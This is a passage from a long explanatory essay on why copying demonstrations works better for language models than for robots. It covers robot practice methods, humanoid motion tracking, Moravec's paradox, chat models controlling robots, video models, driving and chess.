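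Training labels each movement positive if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. The policy then learns from all the recordings, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot works by itself, the label is always set to positive, so the policy produces the kind of movement that went well. This last stage is still a form of copying, but the robot now uses a score to determine which behaviour to copy.

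Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour on the hardest tasks (folding varied laundry and making espresso) and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It also assembled boxes for real use in a factory.

Corrections from an operator would not have been enough. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that it does little to make the robot faster overall. DAgger's theory assumes that the demonstrator always gives the right action, but a person taking over a robot halfway through folding a shirt may not know what that action is.

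### Copying successes or judging movements?

A robot can also improve by imitating only its own successful attempts. If this worked well enough, robots could learn to handle objects with very little reinforcement learning beyond someone to judge which attempts succeeded. In November 2026, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, using simulated robots that had to pick up household objects in different rooms.

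They started with π0.5, which succeeded about 30% of the time, and let it practise on between 1 and 144 tasks, each combining one object with one scene. In each of ten rounds, the robot attempted every task 20 times and then trained on the results, so the largest experiment involved 28,800 attempts. Besides copying successes, the researchers tried two methods that use a value estimate, which is a prediction of how well a movement will turn out, made by a separate network that learns from both successes and failures. One method leaves the policy unchanged, samples 32 possible movements and carries out the one with the highest estimate. The other trains the policy to produce movements with high estimates.

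| Method | Lead over copying successes, one task | Lead, several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of 32 movements | 26 points | 15–21 points |
| Train the policy with the value estimate | 53 points | 43–50 points |

Copying successful attempts improved on the original model, but successful and failed attempts can both contain a mix of good and poor movements. A value estimate can distinguish the good movements from the poor ones, which probably explains much of its advantage over copying successes.

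The gap was also large on tasks the robot had not practised. After practice on enough different tasks, training with the value estimate raised success by up to 58 points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. Practising on one task made the robot worse with unfamiliar objects, and copying successes on 64 tasks still left it about 11 points worse than before practice.

How much practice helped with new tasks depended on how similar they were to the practised ones. Practice with spatulas seemed to help with forks and knives, which need a similar grasp. With wine bottles, the policy trained on the value estimate succeeded only 12% of the time after practising on 144 tasks, well below the original model's rate. On a second benchmark, where the new tasks had little in common with the old ones, neither copying successes nor choosing the best movement improved performance on unpractised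 tasks.

Korniak and colleagues measured success but not speed, and they did not test whether collecting more human demonstrations would have worked as well. Practicing in simulation also saved time and labor. At 30 seconds each, 28,800 attempts would take a real robot 240 hours, and someone would have to put the objects back. Choosing among 32 movements took half a second, more than three times as long as producing one.

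The researchers also chose tasks on which the original model sometimes succeeded. Reinforcement learning needed imitation to produce the first successes, as it did for language models writing proofs.

### Why walking needs a different method

Motion capture produces excellent recordings of people walking. Cameras follow markers on a person's body, and software calculates the position of every joint. But the recordings don't contain the forces that moved the joints. A person carrying a heavy backpack can pass through nearly the same positions as they would without it, even though their muscles have to work harder.

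Software can fit the movement to a robot's proportions, but that doesn't provide the motor commands. The robot may have heavier legs or weaker ankles than the person, and its feet may slip where the person's feet didn't. It may be unable to reach some of the positions without falling.

Approximate commands aren't good enough either, because an upright body is unstable. Suppose we treat a humanoid as a stick balanced on one end, with its weight one metre above the ground. If it starts at rest with its weight slightly to one side and nothing corrects it, the distance grows as

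*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*))

Here *x*₀ is the initial distance, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the weight. An error of 1 cm becomes 2.5 cm after half a second and 11 cm after one second. A real robot can push back with its feet at first, but it soon has to take a step to avoid falling. By contrast, a robot arm that pauses over a table normally stays where it is. So the theorem about systems that stay stable only under the demonstrator's control applies more directly to legs than to arms.

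A person can't easily demonstrate balance by teleoperation, because they would have to control dozens of joints without feeling the robot move. Robots can instead learn balance by trial and error in simulation, where thousands can practise at once and a fall only restarts the program.

A simulation of walking doesn't have to be perfect. The manufacturer knows the robot's size and weight, and much of the ground people walk on is hard and fairly flat. Engineers can vary friction, weights and other uncertain quantities during training so the policy learns to cope with a range of values. A robot that handles objects has to deal with cloth, liquids and thousands of shapes, which are much harder to simulate.

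### People set the target, practice finds the commands

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and for years engineers designed a separate one for each skill. A robot rewarded for moving forwards might learn to walk, but not to dance or get up from the floor. *CLOT* (2026) describes motion tracking, the alternative that has since become popular. A recording of a person sets the robot's target at every moment. The robot earns more reward the closer it stays to the target, and reinforcement learning uses that reward to find the motor commands.

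Motion tracking is only partly imitation learning. The robot copies the positions people pass through, but it has to discover the actions itself, using a score of how well it does.

Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) scaled this up at NVIDIA in *SONIC*. They trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid on 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 graphics processors for a week. In simulation, the largest version, with 42 million parameters, followed 99.6% of recordings showing kinds of movement that were not in its training data. The smallest, with 1.2 million parameters, followed 98.0%. Both are much smaller than robot foundation models, which have billions of parameters.

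An attempt counted as a failure if the height of the robot's body, or of its hands or feet, was off by more than 25 cm. This catches falls but doesn't check whether the robot went to the right place.

Broad training also helped with plain walking and running. Luo and colleagues compared their policy, SONIC, with OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for locomotion, in simulation at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of runs and OpenHomie in 43%. Much of the difference came from running speeds. OpenHomie started to fail above about 2 metres per second, while SONIC remained almost completely stable up to 4.

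The policy completed all 124 movements in simulation and 123 of them on a real G1. How accurately each part of the body moved shows where the simulator differed from reality.

| Average position error | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 21.8 mm | 22.2 mm |
| Feet | 29.0 mm | 53.7 mm |
| Whole body | 22.3 mm | 25.7 mm |

The error nearly doubled at the feet, where the robot touches the ground. Contact also makes manipulation hard to simulate, but walking tolerates the errors better, because a foot that lands 5 cm from its target usually still supports the robot, while a gripper 5 cm off misses the cup.

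By late 2026 one policy could control many bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) trained a tracking policy on 4,096 simulated variants from 16 families of humanoid. It fitted 64 motion recordings to every body, which produced about 262,000 reference movements without new recordings. On a different collection of movements, the policy followed the reference for 30 seconds in 98.3% of tests on bodies it had trained on and 93.5% on unfamiliar variants from the same families.

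Training now takes little time and hardware too. *Trust What Repeats* (2026) cites several projects from the same year that offer to train a humanoid tracker in minutes on a single graphics processor. Collecting demonstrations by teleoperation can't speed up this way, because a person needs at least an hour to record an hour of them.

### Can a robot predict its next step like a word?

In the well-known paper *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction* (2024), Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues taught a humanoid to walk by prediction. They trained the kind of network used in language models on sequences of sensor readings and motor commands, so that at each step it predicted the next reading and the next command. Their robot, a 1.6-metre humanoid called Digit, then walked around San Francisco over a week, on surfaces from concrete to dirt, without any training in the real world.

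The tokens were lists of continuous numbers rather than words or bins, and training minimised squared error instead of log loss over a fixed vocabulary. The method had the same form as language modelling, but without discrete symbols. It still worked well, and in simulated tests the policy was about as good as one trained by reinforcement learning.

The source of the commands matters more for the comparison with text. Radosavovic and colleagues used four kinds of data.

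| Source | Did the network get usable commands? |
|---|---|
| A policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | Yes |
| The manufacturer's own walking controller | No, only the resulting movement |
| Motion capture of people | No |
| YouTube videos of people | No |

Even the manufacturer's controller, which ran on the same robot, couldn't supply action labels, because it specified the force at each joint and the new policy specified positions. Where commands were missing, the network predicted only the movement. These incomplete recordings improved the results, but every command the network learned to copy came from a policy that had already learned to walk by trial and error over billions of simulated steps.

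The experiment shows that behaviour cloning can produce a good walker from modest data. About 27 hours of simulated walking were enough for the real robot to walk. The demonstrator had the same body as the learner, and the recordings included its exact commands, so the experiment avoided the two main obstacles to learning from people. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker had the same advantages.

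### Faster than Usain Bolt

Humanoids have improved quickly at running. When robots first raced alongside people in a half-marathon, in Beijing in April 2025, only six of the 21 starters finished (Mukherjee, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, 2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide the robots throughout. A year later, a robot made by the phone company Honor navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (China Today, *Showcasing Chinese technological speed*, 2026), faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds.

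Sprinting followed the same course. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The best time at the 2025 games was over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Robots also beat the human records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump, although Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that they competed under their own rules and conditions.

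The robots had more trouble stopping. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes how the sprinters collapsed one after another beyond the finish line and staff carried some of them away on stretchers. After an earlier race, the roboticist Dennis Hong said in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) that such speed was a significant milestone because it makes balance, impacts and the strain on motors harder to manage. But he thought it more important to find out whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

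Winning these races takes powerful motors and good cooling as well as good control, so they are weak evidence about any particular training method. But they show that robots can outdo people at a physical skill without being able to copy how people's muscles produce it. A running track is also flat and clear, so the robot needs only to repeat the same few movements for the whole race.

### Where the commands come from

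Robots need more than copying both to handle objects and to walk, but for different reasons. A policy trained to copy teleoperated demonstrations often succeeds at handling objects, and practice then makes it faster and more reliable.

For walking, reinforcement learning has to find the commands from the beginning, and people's movements only show the robot what to aim for.

A humanoid doing housework needs both imitation and trial and error. Luo and colleagues connected their motion tracker to GR00T N1.5, a robot foundation model that learns from teleoperation. For tasks involving the whole body, GR00T outputs 64 numbers that describe the next movement and 14 joint angles for the hands, and the motion tracker moves the body without letting it fall. An operator wearing a headset and trackers records the demonstrations while the same motion tracker keeps the robot balanced. The foundation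 model can learn from these demonstrations only because the robot has already learned to stand by trial and error.

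## Is this the difference that Moravec's paradox describes?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and many see the gap between chatbots and household robots as an instance of it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), for example, argues that the pattern holds in a new form, since AI systems can pass medical licensing exams and write software, but none can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

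### Old skills and new ones

Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that by 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but robots could still barely find and move the pieces.

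Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice how good we are because other people and most animals can do the same. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits, a record in 1873, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits as a test.

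Moravec concluded that robots mainly needed faster computers. He estimated that matching a human brain would take ten trillion operations a second, and expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had doubted this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought even a billion times more processing power might not be enough without new ideas.

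So far, McCarthy's doubts look justified. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, put the brain's processing power at 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure. A single H100 can do roughly that much, and companies train language models on many thousands of these chips. Yet robots still can't keep house, so a shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation.

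Erdil also amends the evolutionary account. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, a brain holds 100 terabytes, while the human genome fits into less than one gigabyte. Genes therefore can't contain the details of how to catch a ball. Evolution must instead have improved the body and how the brain learns, and it did so most for skills that were both old and valuable. Basic communication, for example, is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when nobody else is.

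### Skills nobody writes down

Physical Intelligence, whose robots attempted Holson's household tasks, treats the paradox as a problem of sparse data. People don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. Even an Olympic swimmer's explanation gives a pupil only a starting point. The philosopher Michael Polanyi similarly wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell.

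This reading applies to both early and recent robots. Programmers couldn't write down rules for movement, and when networks began to learn from the web, the web didn't contain the skill either. Moravec came close to the same idea in a reply to commentators, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts. He argued that early AI researchers had captured only the conscious surface of thought, and that the intuitive part needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast computers.

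*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) objects that a seven-year-old can open an unfamiliar drawer and catch a flying toy, while policies trained on more than a million recordings from dozens of robots still fail at tasks like these. The survey concludes that "scale alone cannot explain the gap".

But children also learn language from far less data than machines do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 50 million by the age of seven. Training a language model on 15 trillion tokens uses more than 200,000 times as many words. People clearly learn more efficiently, but there was enough text to make up for the difference. The child's example therefore doesn't rule out that enough robot data would make up for the difference in robotics too.

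### When more data isn't enough

In a 2026 Stanford talk, *Generative Control, Action Chunking, and Moravec's Paradox*, Max Simchowitz proposed an algorithmic reading of the paradox. It rests on a theorem that small errors in copying continuous movements can grow exponentially, which doesn't happen with discrete symbols. Simchowitz calls this "mathematical evidence for Moravec's claim".

If the theorem describes real robots, more demonstrations help surprisingly little. Suppose a policy's error on the recordings falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and its error in use grows from there by 5% a step. A thousand times as many demonstrations would then delay a failure by

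ln 1,000 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 steps

For a robot that receives a command every 20 milliseconds, that is less than three seconds.

The theorem applies only to certain kinds of policy, and Simchowitz argues that robots improved quickly in recent years because developers moved to other kinds, predicting movements in chunks and using generative models such as diffusion policies. The abstract of another talk, *A Mathematical Basis for Moravec's Paradox, and Some Open Problems*, calls the explanation of chunking rigorous and the findings on generative models mainly empirical. The timing of the improvement is weak evidence either way, because robot datasets also grew enormously over the same period.

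### Does imitation explain the paradox?

Imitation can't explain what Moravec originally observed. Decades before anyone trained a large network on text, programs solved calculus problems and played checkers, mostly by following rules that programmers had written and searching through possible steps. The robots of the early 1970s weren't copying anyone either, so missing action labels and badly copied movements can't explain their failures.

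Some of text's advantages also apply to chess and algebra, though. A chess move has an exact and known result, and the program is given the whole position. It can plan many moves ahead without measuring anything, while a person looks at the board and moves the pieces. Exact symbols and known dynamics may therefore help explain both the old contrast and the new one, but the size of the written record can explain only the new one.

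Everyday language and common sense were at first hard for computers. Moravec complained in 1991 that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The Cyc project was trying to supply this knowledge by hand, and its developers expected to need more than 100 million logical sentences. Language models learned much of it by predicting text instead.

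Erdil thinks evolution already explains why fluent chatbots came before capable robots, since language is a new skill in evolutionary terms. In his ranking, chess is easier than language and language is easier than muscle control, and machines have so far mastered them in that order. But language was just as new in 1991, when computers were bad at it. Computers improved because developers gained enough computing power to train them on a huge written record.

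Computer vision also became easier for machines, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, when researchers began to train deep networks on graphics processors. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old, so a skill's age doesn't keep it out of reach. Vision better fits the explanation based on training data. As Physical Intelligence notes, today's perception systems still depend largely on captions and labels, which people can easily put into words.

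Robots don't automatically get the common sense that language models show in writing. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested whether robot policies could pick up an object by a particular part. When the researchers accepted a grip on any part, the success rate roughly doubled. They take this as evidence that the policies can often grasp an object but fail to reason about where to grasp it. But some parts may be harder to grip than others, so the result doesn't completely separate reasoning from dexterity.

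### Chatbots in control of robots

If skill learned from text carried over to movement, a chatbot should be able to operate a robot. In *Claude plays robotics* (2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic gave twelve general chat models control of several bodies, including a simulated humanoid, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and simple systems such as a pendulum. Depending on the test, a model could choose each command itself, write a Python program to choose the commands, train a controller by reinforcement learning, or direct a policy that could already move the robot.

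The researchers paused the simulator during the balancing tests while each model chose its next command. Without the pause, the models would have failed simply because they were too slow. Balancing in real time requires about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

The overall score was a normalised average across bodies and tasks, excluding navigation. It ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. A pretrained policy controlled the movement in some of these tasks, so the scores overstate what the models could do alone. The results varied widely with the kind of control.

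| Task | How the model controlled the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stand a humanoid up | Direct commands, Python or its own trained controller | No model ever succeeded |
| Keep a four-legged robot balanced | Python | The best models managed nearly two seconds |
| 40 kitchen tasks with an arm | Direct commands for the hand's movement | 0% to 5.5% success |
| 11 navigation tasks with a four-legged robot | Directions to a pretrained walking policy | Best score 54 out of 100 |

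Part of the difficulty was working out where things were. On ten of the kitchen tasks, Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor that reported which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was, and Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. More time to reason made little difference to most of the models.

The researchers also paired the chat models with MolmoAct, a policy trained to control robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the chat model could accept, change or replace it. This worked far better than direct control, but on familiar tasks every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview, for instance, overrode too many good proposals. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, it succeeded in a significant share of attempts when Mythos Preview supervised it.

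In informal trials with a real four-legged robot, no model could steer it through a full lap of an office corridor using vision alone. When a glass door reflected the target, Grok 4.1 Fast drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it.

Knowledge that fits into words or code carried over best, such as how to write a balancing program or how to tell when a proposed movement is going wrong. This agrees with the data reading, as does the earlier finding that an ordinary vision-language model completed none of Holson's tasks even after training on demonstrations. But newer chat models also got better at controlling robots without any robotics training, which we wouldn't expect if the problem were a shortage of robot data. Berman and colleagues suggest that better vision, more consistent handling of numbers and a better grasp of three-dimensional space account for much of the improvement.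 The models had also learned from images and by reinforcement learning, so the tests don't isolate what they gained from imitating text.

### What would happen with plentiful robot data?

If a shortage of data explains Moravec's paradox, then once varied recordings become plentiful, robots should improve much as language models did. Physical Intelligence, which doesn't expect to record every possible task, wants a base of physical skills broad enough that each new task needs only a little more data.

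If Simchowitz is right, large datasets could still produce unreliable robots if developers used the wrong kind of policy or recorded demonstrations without corrections. Many leading systems already use chunks and generative models, so the two accounts predict much the same results for them. A better test would be to train a simple policy, which chooses one movement at a time, on an enormous dataset. If it still drifted off course during long tasks while a chunked policy trained on the same data did not, lack of data would be a poor explanation.

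Under the evolutionary account, robots can catch up, but only with far more experience than a person needs. Erdil expects AI to automate the abstract parts of research, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this forecast, but the order of progress within robotics doesn't. Animals ran long before any had hands that could fold a shirt, yet robots now outrun the fastest people and still struggle with housework. Running was easier to practise in simulation, and that apparently mattered more than how long ago it evolved.

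### A law or a set of memorable examples?

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed in *Can robotics take off like GenAI* (2023) that the paradox rests on observation, not theory. Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it even as an observation. Testing it would require measuring how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly discuss the two kinds of task where people and machines differ, because the others are trivial or hopeless.

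| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is | Playing football |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices |

Suppose there are 25 tasks in each of the four boxes. Then knowing whether people find a task hard doesn't help us predict whether machines will. If we leave out the brightness and stock-price boxes, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa, although the tasks themselves haven't changed.

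Allen Newell (1983), a pioneer of AI, called the idea a myth five years before *Mind Children* appeared. He traced it to a split between two groups of researchers, each of which chose the tasks that best suited its methods. Those who worked with symbols chose theorem-proving and games, while those who worked with continuous quantities chose pattern recognition, which the symbol researchers thought intellectually shallow by comparison.

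*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes much the same objection as Narayanan, but only to the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Commenters replied that Moravec's narrower claim still held, because it compares particular skills, such as checkers and walking, and doesn't need to be true of all tasks. One commenter suggested that such mismatches are common because the human range is narrow on most scales, so machines are either far below it or far above it. For example, people can easily hold three items in mind but find it very hard to hold thirty, and that difference is tiny for a computer.

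Narayanan also rejects the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs Moravec admired worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, and reasoning about law or medicine requires the common sense that Moravec counted as hard. The proofs of 2026 are a strong counterexample for mathematics, but a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for most legal arguments. Narayanan warns against using the paradox to predict that robotics will stay hard, because a breakthrough could surprise people, as one did in vision.

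Erdil disagrees with the view that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are unrelated, and proposes a way to predict which skills machines will master first. If evolution has heavily refined a skill, people should differ little in ability and machines should take longer to learn it. Machines should succeed sooner at skills like mathematical research, where the best people far outperform the typical person after the same amount of training. Erdil calls the idea speculative and treats this gap between the best and the typical person as one signal among many. But researchers could test the idea by measuring the gap for a wide range of tasks, including dull ones, and comparing it with when machines learned each task.

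## Which of text's advantages matters most?

Text and robotics differ in almost every way that might matter, so comparing them can't show which difference explains why copying works better for text. Other fields have only some of text's advantages. An advantage isn't necessary if copying works well in a field without it, and it isn't enough if copying works badly in a field that has it.

| Field | Action labels | Same body | Data | Discrete actions | Cheap errors | Result of copying alone |
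|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | Yes | Vast | Yes | Mostly | Broad competence |
| Film of the world | No | No | Vast | No | Yes, until a robot acts on it | Convincing film, unreliable reasoning |
| Driving | Yes | Yes | Large | No | No | Ordinary driving, with weaknesses in unusual situations |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Large | Yes | Yes | Plausible play from game records, grandmaster strength from copying an engine |
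| Operating a computer | Rare at first | Yes | Small at first | Mostly | Mostly | Modest success |
| Handling objects with a robot | With teleoperation | With teleoperation | Growing | No | Sometimes | Frequent success on short, practised tasks |

The table leaves out how much money companies have spent on each field and how much human knowledge its records contain. Both could explain some of the differences in the last column.

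### Film has the data but not the thinking

The internet holds huge amounts of both text and video, and a network can learn from either by predicting what comes next. But Yang, Walker and colleagues noted in *Position* (2024) that language models had changed the real world much more than video generation, which had mostly stayed in entertainment.

Researchers had hoped that video models would learn about the physical world as people do, through observation. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, a June 2025 essay on the blog *Learning and Control*, Sergey Levine suggests that language models instead learned from the products of human thought, which lets them copy some of our mental representations without the learning process that created them. He calls this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

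In the interview with Patel, Levine gave the example of a camera pointing out of a window. A network could lower its prediction error by learning how pedestrians behave in crowds or how clouds form. Suppose, for illustration, that the clouds contain 1,000 bits of hard-to-predict detail a second, and a pedestrian's decision to cross the road contains 1 bit. Predicting the clouds 1% better then lowers the loss by 10 bits, ten times as much as predicting the pedestrian perfectly. Someone describing the same street in writing would probably mention the pedestrian and leave out most of the detail in the clouds.

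Three months after the essay, Google DeepMind published the best evidence against it. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, and had it generate a video of the solution. Veo 3 could outline objects, remove them from a scene in a physically sensible order, and move a circle through a maze, all without being trained for these tasks. It solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier. If the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, Veo 3 would need to succeed on only about one attempt in seven to reach 78%.

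Some of this skill came from text. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so the video model must have contributed there.

Later tests were less encouraging. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators on 27 kinds of task, such as packing a bag or folding a flat pattern into a solid. Under the strictest scoring, a video had to complete the task without breaking any rule. The best model, Seedance 2.0, managed this 14.0% of the time, while people solved 97.1% of the tasks. Failures included a cup that stayed on a tilted laptop instead of rolling off and a second car that appeared halfway through a maze. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77% for visual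 quality but only 1.6% for successful reasoning.

The comparison with people exaggerates the gap. People could draw their answer or describe it aloud, while the models had to render every frame correctly. The benchmark also includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed in a trial and at least one had solved, so it is difficult for models by design.

Video models also rarely correct themselves. Like diffusion policies, they usually turn noise into a whole clip over many steps. When the researchers examined the unfinished clips of four models, a wrong solution turned into a right one in fewer than 1% of the transitions they checked. In up to 25%, one wrong solution replaced another. Language models that write out their reasoning are much better at recovering from mistakes, but they learned much of that through reinforcement learning. So the gap between text and video reflects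 differences in training as well as in what people record.

More training can close some of the gap. Training the video model Wan2.2 further on a million synthetic reasoning examples raised its strict success rate from 2.3% to 11.0%. The model improved most on tasks resembling the examples. Levine's argument still fits the evidence on reasoning, but it would be wrong to conclude that a network can learn only surface appearances from film.

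### Film as preparation for robots

Robot control is a fairer test of what models can learn from video, because video shows movement and text mostly doesn't. Many robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on pictures and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a second family, world-action models, which start from a video generator and learn to predict both future images and the robot's actions.

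DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on unfamiliar verbs and movements, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Adding 12 minutes of video of people, without any commands, improved its results on unfamiliar tasks by over 42% in relative terms, so a success rate of 40% would rise to about 57%.

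*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) compared models that started from video with models that started from language on eight simulated benchmarks and found no substantial overall gap. The video-based models did better in situations like those in their training, and the language-based models did better in unfamiliar ones. On a test that changed the camera angle, lighting and other conditions, a language-based model scored 74.1% and a video-based one 51.5%. Neither had broad robot pretraining. Wang and colleagues think errors build up as the video-based models predict further into the future.

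This result seems to conflict with DreamZero's, perhaps because the two tests measured different things. DreamZero had to make new movements, whereas much of the simulated test changed how a familiar task looked. Film may teach more about how things move, and captioned pictures more about recognising them in a new setting.

Wang and colleagues also built their own video-based model, which succeeded in 82.5% of 120 trials with a real robot arm, compared with 55.0% for the language-based π0.5. They trained their model on about 6,400 hours of recordings, including 1,442 hours of first-person film. The film had no action labels, so they used it to train only the part of the network that predicts images, and the model had to learn commands from the robot recordings and simulated demonstrations.

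*Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that video-based models often made better progress towards the right object and disturbed other objects less. Its evidence comes from simulation and doesn't establish that predicting the future caused the improvement.

These results limit how much Levine's argument explains. Robots that start from language aren't clearly ahead, though we might expect them to be if text's main advantage were that it records human thought. The record of thought seems to matter more for reasoning than for movement. The video models also follow written instructions, so they aren't examples of learning from film alone.

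Levine expects that having a purpose will help a robot learn from video. He told Patel that someone who watches sport for a year before learning that they will have to play tennis has wasted much of that year. Had they known beforehand, they would have watched the tennis players' strokes. Training a network to predict video and actions together may have a similar effect, because only some of the changes in a scene help the network choose what to do.

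### Driving has the labels but not the safety

Cars can record their drivers' commands, so driving data includes action labels, and the learner controls the same kind of vehicle as the human drivers. Companies have collected large amounts of this data. But steering is continuous, and a serious mistake can kill someone.

Copying drivers does improve with scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes a series of models that learned to predict how road users move and then controlled a car in closed-loop tests, where each decision affects what happens next. Failures fell as a power law as the computing power for pretraining grew. Earlier studies had found that better predictions on recordings often didn't lead to better driving, but they compared different kinds of model instead of changing the scale.

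Improvement that follows a power law can still be too slow for a dangerous task. If each tenfold increase in computing power halves the failures, reducing them by a factor of 1,000 would take ten halvings, and therefore ten billion times as much computing power. A chatbot can be useful long before that, since its users can often check what it writes.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied networks that learn to drive by imitation from camera images, and found that larger models improve faster once they have plenty of data. The choice of recordings matters as well. A study summarised in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that adding rare situations helped more than adding random ones.

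A network trained by imitation can also learn the wrong behavior from accurate data. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the network predicts its next movement ten times a second. A network that always repeats the last movement is right 299 times out of 300, but it never sets off when the light turns green. Researchers call this the copycat problem, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) proposes combining imitation with reinforcement learning to address it. *DAP* (2025) similarly warns that a network trained only by imitation can neglect important parts of the scene.

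A common remedy is to train on both objectives at once:

total loss = imitation loss + *w* × reinforcement learning loss

The imitation loss keeps the car driving like a person, while the reinforcement learning loss penalises results such as collisions. The weight *w* sets the balance between them. The copycat paper describes an earlier system that combined the two in this way, using a lot of real driving data, and became more robust in difficult situations. Developers of language models and of robots that handle objects combine imitation and reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

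Driving shows that labels, a matching body and plenty of data aren't enough for a reliable system when mistakes are dangerous. It shows less clearly that copying works worse for movement than for text, because we judge the two by different standards. A language model that made a serious mistake once in 1,000 answers would be excellent, but nobody would accept a car that crashed once in 1,000 journeys.

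### Chess has the convenience but not the breadth

Chess is almost as convenient to imitate as text. A game record contains every move exactly, the learner chooses from the same moves as the players, and the rules determine the next position. A blunder can lose the game, so mistakes aren't very recoverable, but starting another game takes almost no effort.

*The Chess Transformer* (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on game records alone. The model learned to produce plausible games and picked up the rules without anyone programming them in. The study focused more on whether the moves were plausible than on how strong they were.

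Much stronger play came from copying a better demonstrator. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports that a network with 270 million parameters reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, without searching ahead. Under the standard rating formula,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. Against an opponent rated 2,500 on the same scale, the network should score about 91%. Its rating was lower against other programs.

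However, the network had learned from the chess engine Stockfish, not from people. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm, or training a network to reproduce the results of a program that looks many moves ahead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes networks trained on Stockfish's annotations, which reached grandmaster level, from those trained only on lists of moves. Stockfish plays much better than any person, and it can evaluate any position a researcher chooses, whereas a game record gives only one move for each position that arose.

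A model can also learn from practice instead of demonstrations. The chess network BT4 learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and beat a player rated above 2,100 in all five of their games.

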